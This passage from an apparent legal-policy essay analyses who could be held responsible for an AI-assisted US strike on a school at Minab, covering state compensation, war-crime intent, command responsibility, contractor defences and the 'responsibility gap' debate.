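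Iran has no obvious court in which to claim compensation for Minab. When it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, it relied partly on a 1955 treaty that Washington has since ended. The two countries settled that case in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability. The United States also compensated China for bombing its embassy in Belgrade. Both payments followed political negotiation, which is the most likely route to compensation for Minab too.

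Individual criminal liability requires more than a breach by the state. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. That standard is for deciding whether a case deserves prosecution and is well below what a court needs to convict. The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires that a person intentionally directed the attack at a civilian target, and an officer who sincerely believed that the school was a naval building lacks that intent. Other courts have required less. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

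So it matters what each person knew. The analyst noted that this particular site had changed, but apparently no commander saw the note. Commanders reportedly did see the alerts, but these indicated only that the intelligence was old. An officer who approved a target despite such an alert knew there was a risk but not that there was a school. Whether that amounts to recklessness depends on how specific the alert was and how easy it would have been to check. An officer whose screen showed no alert was at most careless. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), which analyses the strike under targeting law, treats learning and reform as part of what the law demands, and those don't have to wait for proof of anyone's intent.

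The International Criminal Court is unlikely to hear the case, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member, but an American court-martial could. US military law also punishes dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough, so prosecutors would not have to prove a war crime. In practice, the military has preferred milder measures. It disciplined 16 people over Kunduz but charged nobody with a crime, because it judged the attack unintentional. After Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

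Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to stop or punish their subordinates' crimes, such as a general who ignores reports of murdered prisoners. A prosecutor has to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and did not take reasonable measures. The doctrine fits Minab badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may not be one if everyone below the commander was honestly mistaken. Maven cannot count as the subordinate, since a program cannot commit a crime. A commander who personally approved the strike, or who ordered the staff to skip the checks, would have to answer for that decision directly.

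Developers have the fewest duties towards the victims, and owe most of their duties to the government under contract. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a suit by families of people killed on Flight 655 against the United States and the companies that built Aegis. The court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the armed forces target in combat, even by mistake. A defence that the Supreme Court recognised in 1988 also protects military contractors whose products followed precise specifications approved by the government, if they warned the government of dangers that they knew about and it did not.

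That last condition gives a supplier a good reason to disclose faults. If the border staff's supplier knows that its classifier labels one ordinary camp in ten as a hospital, it must tell the staff or lose this protection. A sensible contract would also require the supplier to log every output, keep old versions working and help any inquiry. A developer who knowingly helps somebody commit a war crime can also be criminally liable, but nothing reported about Minab suggests that a developer did so.

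### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they can control it or at least predict what it will do. When a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, its maker and user may be unable to do either, and it would be unfair to blame them for the result. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a war crime committed by such a weapon could not justly be blamed on the programmer, the commander or the weapon itself.

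Many military lawyers reply that somebody always decides to build, buy, configure and use the system, and that existing law can be applied to those people once the facts are known.

The Minab strike supports the lawyers on the first point, because the failure was largely predictable. An analyst had noticed the change, auditors had criticised the database in 2020, and the platform reportedly displayed alerts. Each step belonged to an identifiable office, and people at several of these offices could have stopped the strike with an ordinary check. Existing ideas of responsibility are enough to ask why they didn't.

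But "once the facts are known" is a hard condition to meet. Nine months later, Congress and the victims' families have to rely on anonymous sources, and no outsider can say who dismissed which alert. The law on state responsibility may be adequate, but it does little for anyone who cannot prove a breach. AI did not cause this secrecy, but it adds evidence that is easy to lose, such as a superseded model or a screen that nobody saved.

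Complete facts might not be enough to hold any individual responsible either. Suppose an inquiry found that one person failed to update the database, another built a tool without a link to it, a third dismissed an alert, and a fourth trusted a recommendation too much. Each might have been mildly careless and none a criminal, even though 157 people had died. This problem of many hands existed in 1999, so AI did not create it. Software can make it worse by involving a developer and a person who configures the system, and by giving each officer a defensible reason to think somebody else had checked.

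Matthias's argument applies much better to a model that revises itself. The border model described earlier learned mostly from drone flights over large build-ups, then gave 9% for a small one when the correct figure was 61%. No one chose or approved the 9%, and no one could easily have foreseen it. It still seems fair to ask who allowed the model to learn from its own flights without a limit or a review, because that person could have foreseen that something would go wrong, even if not what. Responsibility then attaches to the earlier decision to permit unsupervised revision rather than to the error itself.

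International law hardly covers the officer who permitted the learning, since that officer planned no attack. National rules can, but only if they give the job to a named person before anything goes wrong. Otherwise an inquiry will tend to blame whoever was closest to the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The duty officer who followed an 8.6% figure is an example, since she would be easy to identify and discipline, and the staff's procedure for approving revisions would stay as it was.

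Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's September article *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If the software compares old and new images, it could catch the next converted building, but it will also miss some. The command should therefore decide now which officer answers for a target that the software wrongly confirms, and keep the software version that confirmed it.
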